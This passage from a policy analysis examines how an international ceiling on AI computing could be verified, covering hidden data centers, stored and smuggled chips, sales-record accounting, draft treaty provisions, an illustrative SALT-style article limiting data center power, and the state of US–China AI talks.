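The other 55 percent therefore includes sites that nobody has hidden but Epoch AI hasn't researched. It may also include sites that their owners have worked hard to hide, and the coverage figure doesn't show how much of the 55 percent is in each group. Epoch AI thinks the many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing performance.

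Even a much higher figure would be a poor guide to how well a country could hide sites, because most of the sites on the map are in the United States, where permits and local newspapers help researchers. A country under a chip ceiling could restrict access to permits and local reporting. A government could test concealment by withholding the locations of some real sites in a region and seeing how many of them outside analysts find.

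### Chips waiting for power

Even a complete map of data centers would omit chips that no one has installed. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation. The remaining 4 million or so would have nearly four times the computing performance of Colossus 2.

That gap comes from an assumption that chips start running one quarter after their sale, but the true delay varies. For CoreWeave, the AI cloud company that rents converted bitcoin mines, Epoch AI assumes the delay fell from a quarter in early 2025 to about five weeks at the end of the year. If every owner took about five weeks, only about 1.6 million H100e would have been waiting. An observer could not easily tell whether a country with more uninstalled chips than this was hoarding them or had fallen behind on construction.

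CoreWeave also shows how quickly waiting chips can be put to use. After resolving delays it had reported in the third quarter of 2025, the company deployed more than 50,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips within weeks of getting access to the data center infrastructure, its managers later told investors. If these were B200s, they added computing power equal to about 126,000 H100s. The managers' statement doesn't reveal how many of the chips had been in storage, but it suggests that chips can be installed soon after a hall is finished, which gives observers little warning.

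CoreWeave probably had more chips waiting for power at the end of the year. Epoch AI's modelled estimate is 79,000, which CoreWeave has not confirmed. But Epoch also estimates that CoreWeave had about 520,000 GPUs in total and had already installed about 496,000, which leaves only about 24,000. The calculation Epoch describes also gives a smaller number. It assumes that CoreWeave would bring 145 to 200 MW online in early 2026 and had already bought chips for about 40 percent of that, or between 26,000 and 36,000 chips at roughly 2.2 kW each.

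Manufacturers also hold stock. At the end of 2025, Nvidia had $21 billion of unsold or undelivered inventory, equal to about four weeks of its recent sales. Epoch AI's ownership figures exclude this inventory.

Stored chips give off no heat and need no substation, so none of the visible proxies would reveal them, and the building that held them would look like an ordinary warehouse from above. A million H100e is equivalent to about 395,000 B200s, or 5,500 racks of 72. At two square metres per rack, they would fit in 11,000 square metres, about a ninth of the area Khazna gives for its Ajman facility.

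Cost discourages companies from stockpiling chips. Epoch AI puts the price of a GPU at $30,000 to $40,000 or more, so 395,000 of them would tie up at least $12 billion to $16 billion, and they would lose value as newer chips came out. A government preparing to leave an agreement might accept that loss. Like the spare missiles that SALT I did not count, stored chips would add nothing until someone installed them at a working site with enough power and cooling to run them. A country with many half-empty data halls or bitcoin mines would therefore gain more from a secret store than one whose sites were full.

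### Smuggled chips

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and buyers have repeatedly evaded the rules. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, collects reported cases in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order of servers with 2,400 H100s for a Chinese customer. In Singapore, authorities arrested three people on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million.

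Larger cases have followed. Epoch AI cites a 2026 US indictment that accuses several employees of Supermicro, the server maker, of illegally supplying China with Nvidia servers worth at least $500 million and perhaps as much as $2.5 billion. It also reports an allegation that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centers than it had ordered from Nvidia. The missing chips may have gone to China. If the allegation is true, detecting the shortfall required both Megaspeed's order records and a count of the chips in its data centers.

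Customs records can show similar gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the $50,000 per H100 that the 2,400-chip order implies, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 64,000 H100s. The same money would buy more performance if the servers held newer chips. But differences in how the two countries classify goods could explain part of the gap.

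Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting provide evidence for nearly 300,000 of these. The rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling, which is why the range is so wide.

The uncertainty is large compared with China's recorded supply. *How to Catch a GPU* attributes 1.12 million H100e to China, a figure that probably leaves out smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's range would bring the total to between 1.4 and 2.7 million. If China had agreed to a ceiling of 1.5 million, no one could tell from the records whether it was complying.

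Some of these chips may be in data centers analysts already know about. Satellite images of a known Chinese site would not reveal whether its chips were Huawei's or smuggled Nvidia models, as the uncertainty over Bayin Ulanqab illustrates. Running all 660,000 H100e would take roughly 550 MW of IT power if the chips were B200s, or 960 MW if they were H100s. That is too much for one inconspicuous building, but dozens of ordinary buildings could handle it.

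### How far sales records limit the hidden stock

A country can't hide more chips than manufacturers have made, and the industry is concentrated enough for outsiders to estimate production. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today.

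Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many chips might be unaccounted for. Epoch AI could attribute 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to particular companies. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million went to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think a closer search could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million untraced. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

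The 15.7 million chips are probably H100-equivalents (H100e), so the number of physical chips could be quite different. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing performance at the end of 2025, which would be 14.3 million H100e. Adding its estimates of 0.55 million for xAI and 0.85 million for CoreWeave gives exactly 15.7 million.

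Nobody traced the 15.7 million chip by chip. Epoch AI starts from the revenue of the chip makers and estimates each large customer's share. Analysts attributed about 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft, for example. Data center products brought in about 88 percent of that revenue, so Microsoft's share of data center sales was 19 ÷ 0.88, or roughly 21 percent. Epoch AI also adjusts for the lower prices that the largest customers pay:

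chips per dollar, relative to the average customer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

Here h is the large customers' share of the market, about 50 percent, and d is their discount, 5 to 10 percent. With these values, they get 3 to 6 percent more chips than one would estimate from their spending alone.

Estimates of chip purchases can be accurate enough to compare with the number of chips at known sites. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100 equivalents in the first three quarters of 2025, and that its Abilene site had about 250,000 installed by September. Abilene was Oracle's largest project, so it could plausibly have received half of the total. Under an agreement, the parties could ask Oracle where the other half was.

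Errors that are small relative to such large totals can still be as big as the hidden stock. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a mistake in subtracting Oracle's chips inflated the "Other" category by around 1 million H100e until April 2026. That is as much as Koopmanschap and Barten consider unaccounted for.

Sales records alone would not rule out a secret site with a million H100e, almost as large as Colossus 2. Satellites would very likely find a site that size, since it would need hundreds of megawatts. But they would probably miss the same million H100e if they were spread across a thousand small sites or stored in a warehouse.

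A more basic objection is that knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the ownership data does not cover which countries the chips are in, and American companies often build data centers abroad. The calculation treats chips as accounted for once a large company owns them. Under a treaty, however, the other side would suspect the government, which could ask its largest companies to hide some of their chips. To rule this out, the parties would have to match each company's purchases with the chips at its sites, as in the Megaspeed case.

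The end-of-2025 figures are already out of date. Epoch AI reports that the total computing performance of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If sales were about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 and kept growing at that rate, the world total would have reached roughly 40 million H100e by the end of September 2026. If 22 percent of that total still had no named company as owner, the untraced part would have grown from 4.5 million to almost 9 million.

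That share may have changed, and more kinds of chip now have more than one possible owner. Epoch AI attributed all TPUs to Google through 2025, but Broadcom, which supplies them, planned to start selling them to other customers, such as Anthropic. Broadcom's TPU shipments reached 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026.

An agreement could stop the stock of untraced chips from growing by tracking every new chip from the factory to a declared site. The search for hidden chips would then cover only those made before tracking began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to be the hardest part of enforcement, and a ceiling would prolong it. Without a ceiling, new production would soon make an old stock of a million H100e unimportant. If total numbers were frozen near their 2025 level, that stock would stay at about 5 percent of the world's AI computing performance and would equal more than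 half of what China probably had then.

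## How a chip ceiling could be written in visible units

Chips are easy to hide in warehouses and small buildings, yet most published plans for limiting AI by treaty would count chips rather than the buildings, cooling towers or power lines around them. *How to Catch a GPU* lists the measures in eight such proposals. Two would cap chip production, and seven would keep a register of chip locations. To find undeclared facilities, six would use satellites and five would monitor electric power. None of the listed measures caps server halls, cooling equipment or megawatts.

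Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than data centers because chips are closer to the AI activity that governments want to regulate and come from a narrow supply chain. Secret data centers may also be hard to detect, and distributed training lets many of them work as one. A ceiling in visible units has to have advantages that outweigh these problems, mainly that it needs less access and could start sooner.

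### A draft treaty that counts chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes a full draft treaty that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of their estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

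The rules on chips are there to enforce the limit on training. Any cluster of more than 16 H100e would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. The number 16 comes partly from the time an undeclared cluster would need to break the ban. For 16 H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed, that is

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 2 years

The draft therefore sets no ceiling on how many chips a country may have. A country could own ten million if inspectors monitored them. Its closest provision to a ceiling lets the draft's governing council, initially the United States and China, limit how many AI chips the world produces each year, to stop a country from building up a stock it could use soon after leaving the agreement.

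Each country would have 120 days to register its clusters, giving the location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers of the chips. It would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would still count until officials certified their destruction. A large stock of chips in a warehouse would count too, unlike spare missiles under SALT I.

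Satellites and power data serve as checks on the register. Scher and colleagues rate how useful each would be to a foreign government and estimate when countries would register clusters of each size:

| Cluster size | Satellites and aircraft | Electric power data | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | Very useful | Very useful | Day 1 |
| 10,000 H100e | Very useful | Very useful | Day 1 |
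| 1,000 H100e | Somewhat useful | No use listed | Day 10 |
| 100 H100e | No use listed | No use listed | Day 100 |
| 16 H100e | No use listed | No use listed | Year 2 |

The last row doesn't fit the treaty text, whose 120-day deadline applies to every cluster above the limit. For small clusters, the draft relies mainly on mandatory reporting, sales records, inspections and informants.

Article X of the draft takes its rules on national technical means from SALT I, including the bans on interference and deliberate concealment, but leaves out SALT I's exemption for existing construction practices. The draft also defines national technical means, which the Cold War treaties never did, and its definition includes thermal images, intercepted signals and cyber operations.

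Scher and colleagues would also ban research into more efficient AI chips, partly because a data center that uses less electricity is easier to hide. Under a ceiling on power, the ban would stop the performance of a 10 GW allowance from growing once owners had installed the best existing chips. But chip design happens indoors, and the main AI hardware companies employ about a million people, by the paper's estimate. Only a few thousand of them may be crucial researchers, however.

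### Proposals closer to a visible limit

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the SALT model. It suggests that an agreement could restrict the size, number and location of large computing facilities, and it treats a data center that exceeds a capacity or networking limit as a violation in itself. It doesn't propose a figure for either limit.

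The paper's ten verification methods fall into three groups by the access they need. Remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence need little or no access. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers need the other government's permission. Location tracking and automatic reports of unauthorised use need changes to the chips.

Wasil and colleagues also describe ways to evade each of the low-access methods. An owner could put a data center inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use, or build it underground and pump the heat into a large body of water. A site cooled that way would have no cooling towers, so a limit that counted only cooling towers would not cover it.

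Baker and colleagues would instead measure power from inside data centers. One of their six verification layers uses power meters and other sensors to check that the work an owner declares accounts for all the computing its chips did, which requires access to the site. They think whistleblower programs and interviews could provide some assurance with little preparation, while the more technical layers still need a lot of research. A limit on visible infrastructure could be useful while that research is done.

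Governments have already used visible units to restrict data centers domestically, as Texas did when it paused grid connections. But Texas could use permits and surveys, and a treaty between rivals would need tighter wording.

### An illustrative article

The following text is an illustration and not an existing proposal. It adapts the main provisions of SALT I to data centers.

1. **Counted item.** Each party shall limit the data centers on its territory to a combined 10 GW of IT power. The IT power of a site is the amount that its electricity supply or its cooling equipment can support, whichever is smaller. The electricity supply includes the grid connection and every generator on the site, fixed or mobile.
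2. **Size threshold.** Every site of 10 MW or more counts, unless the other party's inspectors have confirmed within the past six months that it holds no AI chips. Buildings less than 10 km apart with the same owner or operator count as one site.
3. **Replacement.** A party may replace the computing equipment inside a counted site. A party at its ceiling may not install cooling fans at a new site until it has removed the cooling equipment and transformers from old sites with the same total IT power.
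4. **Concealment.** No party shall bury, cover or disguise the substations, generators or cooling equipment of a counted site. If the cooling equipment is not visible from above, the electricity supply alone determines the site's IT power.
5. **Consultation.** A joint commission shall exchange lists of sites every six months, answer each party's questions within 60 days, and review the counting rules every year.

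Using the smaller of the two quantities in the first paragraph avoids most double counting of backup generators. It would also help at a site like Omaha, where the cooling towers might support more than twice the estimated IT power. An owner could add the missing capacity later, but adding fans or a substation would take months and would usually be visible.

Judging by Clymer's test, the 10 MW threshold is about as low as satellites can support. The Federation of American Scientists focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW.

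The replacement rule follows SALT I, which required the Soviets to start dismantling old launchers by the time a new submarine began sea trials. The corresponding event for a data center is the installation of cooling fans, which at Omaha came roughly four to eight months before a building went into operation. The rule requires the party to finish removing the old equipment before the fans are installed, because a data center can start running much faster than a navy can commission a submarine.

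The concealment ban covers only outdoor equipment, so the chips can stay hidden indoors. It would still cause trouble in hot countries, where builders often have good reasons to put substations indoors. The commission could allow this if the owner declared the substation's capacity and agreed to a visit.

The 60-day deadline is there because the dispute over the Soviet silos of 1973 took almost four years to settle, and the annual review because seven years passed between SALT I and SALT II. Scher and colleagues propose a faster process for urgent cases, in which the head of their technical body could change some limits immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it.

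### Ten gigawatts over five years

Ten gigawatts of IT power would run about 4.8 million Nvidia B200s, which together would have the performance of 12 million H100s. That is about 11 times the performance of Colossus 2.

Performance per watt at the largest sites has been doubling about every 23 months, or growing 1.44-fold a year. If this continued for five years and owners then refilled their sites with the newest chips, a fixed ceiling would permit

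12.1 million × 1.44⁵ ≈ 74 million H100e

This is six times the original performance. With growth of 1.6-fold a year, near the top of the plausible range, it would be about ten times the original. The next table assumes the central rate and compares a fixed ceiling with ceilings that fall by 15 or 30 percent a year. Performance is in millions of H100e.

| Year | Fixed ceiling of 10 GW | Ceiling falling 15% a year | Ceiling falling 30% a year |
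|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 (10 GW) | 12 (10 GW) |
| 1 | 17 | 15 (8.5 GW) | 12 (7.0 GW) |
| 2 | 25 | 18 (7.2 GW) | 12 (4.9 GW) |
| 3 | 36 | 22 (6.1 GW) | 12 (3.4 GW) |
| 4 | 51 | 27 (5.2 GW) | 12 (2.4 GW) |
| 5 | 74 | 33 (4.4 GW) | 12 (1.7 GW) |

Few owners would replace every chip at once, because new servers and network equipment for 10 GW would cost about $260 billion, based on Epoch AI's cost estimates. If owners replaced a fifth of their chips each year, the fixed ceiling would permit about 41 million H100e in year 5, or 3.4 times the starting level.

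The increase could also come sooner than the table shows. Based on the published plans for Nvidia's Vera Rubin, 10 GW of these chips would provide 20 to 35 million H100e. Under a fixed ceiling, the table reaches those levels only in the second or third year.

To keep performance constant, the ceiling has to fall each year by

1 − 1 ÷ (annual growth in performance per watt)

which is about 30 percent at the central rate. Negotiators might guess the rate wrong, but the mistake would be fairly small. If performance per watt grew 1.6-fold a year under a ceiling that fell by 30 percent, permitted performance would rise by about 75 percent in five years. If it grew only 1.26-fold, at the bottom of the range, performance would fall by almost half. A fixed ceiling would let it grow at least threefold in either case.

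A ceiling that fell this fast would be much harder to negotiate. In the first year, a party at its limit would have to dismantle 3 GW, or three sites the size of Colossus 2. The SALT II total was to fall only once, by about 6 percent. A country that kept its old chips would have only 2 million H100e left after five years. China would have particular reason to object, because its chips may not improve that fast.

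Small sites would undermine even the falling ceiling. A data center just under the 10 MW threshold could hold 12,000 H100e at the start and about 73,000 in year 5. A hundred such sites would then hold 7.3 million H100e, more than half of what the falling ceiling allowed at all the counted sites. The threshold would have to fall as well, to a level at which analysts could no longer reliably tell data centers from other buildings in satellite images.

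Better algorithms would be another problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train an AI to a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 243 in five years, so the same computing performance could produce far more capable models. The trend may not last, but inspectors couldn't tell whether it had continued by counting buildings or chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on algorithms and check compliance through interviews and informants.

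### The case for visible limits

A visible limit could begin early because each government already has satellites and could make a first count of large sites without the other's permission. Better technical verification may take years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chip-monitoring features that could withstand covert tampering by a capable government. Countries would then still have to produce the new chips or modify old ones.

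Checking the limit would also reveal little about a company's business, because an observer who counts cooling towers does not see the company's models, training data or customers. Companies and their governments would be far less willing to accept the draft treaty's inspectors, who would review the code and data of every training run above 10²² operations.

A limit on power applies to chips of any origin. Smuggled chips and chips from a new domestic manufacturer may be missing from sales records, but they still need electricity and cooling. If they are at a large site, the site's power counts toward the ceiling whether or not anyone knows what is inside.

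The strongest reason for a power ceiling may be that it would slow a country that left the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that because their draft leaves existing chips in place, a country that defied it might need little time to begin prohibited training. Dismantling the chips and their supply chain could extend that time to a decade or more, but they chose a more permissive agreement to keep the benefits of existing AI. A power ceiling falls between these options. A country that wanted to use far more chips would first have to build or convert large sites, and new ones usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation. Cryptocurrency mines would be quicker to convert, so the illustrative article counts them unless inspectors visit.

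### The case against

Counting every large data center would restrict a lot of ordinary computing. The 403 American sites that Guidi and colleagues studied have about 16 GW of capacity, so the United States could exceed a 10 GW limit even without counting its bitcoin mines. Owners could get exemptions by admitting inspectors, but many might refuse, since hardly any Texas projects would even let the grid operator publish their energy use.

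Raising the ceiling to cover ordinary sites would have the same drawback as an allowance for bitcoin mines, because a country could later use the extra power for AI. A ceiling of 25 GW would then allow 2.5 times the intended performance.

A power limit also rewards denser and more efficient hardware. An owner who can't add power can legally add performance only by getting more from each megawatt, so chip designers would have a larger market for efficiency gains, which the ceiling doesn't count. It is unclear how much difference this would make, because electricity is already scarce enough at many sites that companies want efficient chips anyway.

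Estimates from outside would leave room for a sizable violation. Even if errors at individual sites largely cancelled out and the national total were within 10 percent of the truth, 10 percent of the ceiling is 1 GW, slightly more than the IT power of Colossus 2. Whether such estimates meet the "adequate" standard of the 1970s depends on how much harm a country could do with one such site before the other side responded.

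On balance, the growth in chip performance is a stronger objection to a long agreement than to a short one, and SALT I's five-year term would be too long for this technology. Under a fixed ceiling with a two-year term, performance would roughly double at the central growth rate, even if owners replaced every chip. The parties could then set a new ceiling using two more years of evidence about the chips.

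### What inspectors and chip records would add

Inspectors could identify the type of chip, which is the weakest step in the estimate, and count the chips rack by rack. Scher and Thiergart think such visits could begin immediately if governments allowed them, and that inspectors could leave cameras behind to check that no chips are removed.

Once both sides know the chip types, the ceiling can apply to performance instead of power. Suppose a company replaced 40,000 B200s with 40,000 Vera Rubin chips. By Nvidia's figures, the site's performance would rise from about 101,000 to 354,000 H100e, and the company would need to fit the increase within its country's allowance. Under a power ceiling, the swap would use no more of the allowance if the site's power supply and cooling stayed the same.

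Visible equipment would still help check the records. The 40,000 B200s would need about 84 MW of IT power, so if the site's equipment could support 300 MW, the other side would have good reason to ask why. This check would miss smaller discrepancies. A site with 117 MW could run 56,000 B200s, but an outside estimate that was too low by a factor of 1.4 would match the declared 40,000. The owner could then hide 16,000 chips from outside observers, though an inspector would find 778 racks where the register implied 556.

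A false register is harder to maintain if someone else has records of the same chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that foreign inspectors check samples of manufacturers' sales data, so companies would not have to hand over all of it. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that could also report their locations by answering signals from servers around the world. The response time limits how far the chip can be from each server. The method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted it could fake the location.

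### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun official talks on AI, but the published accounts do not indicate that the talks cover limits on chips or ways to verify such limits. After a summit in late September 2026, the two governments agreed to continue a dialogue and set up a channel for warnings about dangerous incidents. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought an incident notification system was possible but did not expect talks on comprehensive AI governance. One of them, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations allowed.

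In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a slightly broader agenda. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of the technology.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese summary promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* notes that neither side announced a major breakthrough. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,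 Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but satellites could not check whether either country kept that promise.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and Global Times reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Such rules would complicate a ceiling because China would probably ask the United States to relax its chip controls in exchange for accepting one. Without American chips, China would get much less performance from the same number of megawatts.

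The incident channel could still provide part of what a ceiling needs. Paul Triolo, an adviser on Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, expects that each government would need a domestic system for reporting serious incidents, an agreed threshold for notifying the other side, and probably dedicated technical staff. The same staff could later exchange lists of data centers and answer questions about satellite images. The staged plan of Scher and colleagues pairs secure communication channels with confidential annual disclosures of major AI systems, including data center locations and capacities, and introduces binding limits only in the next stage.
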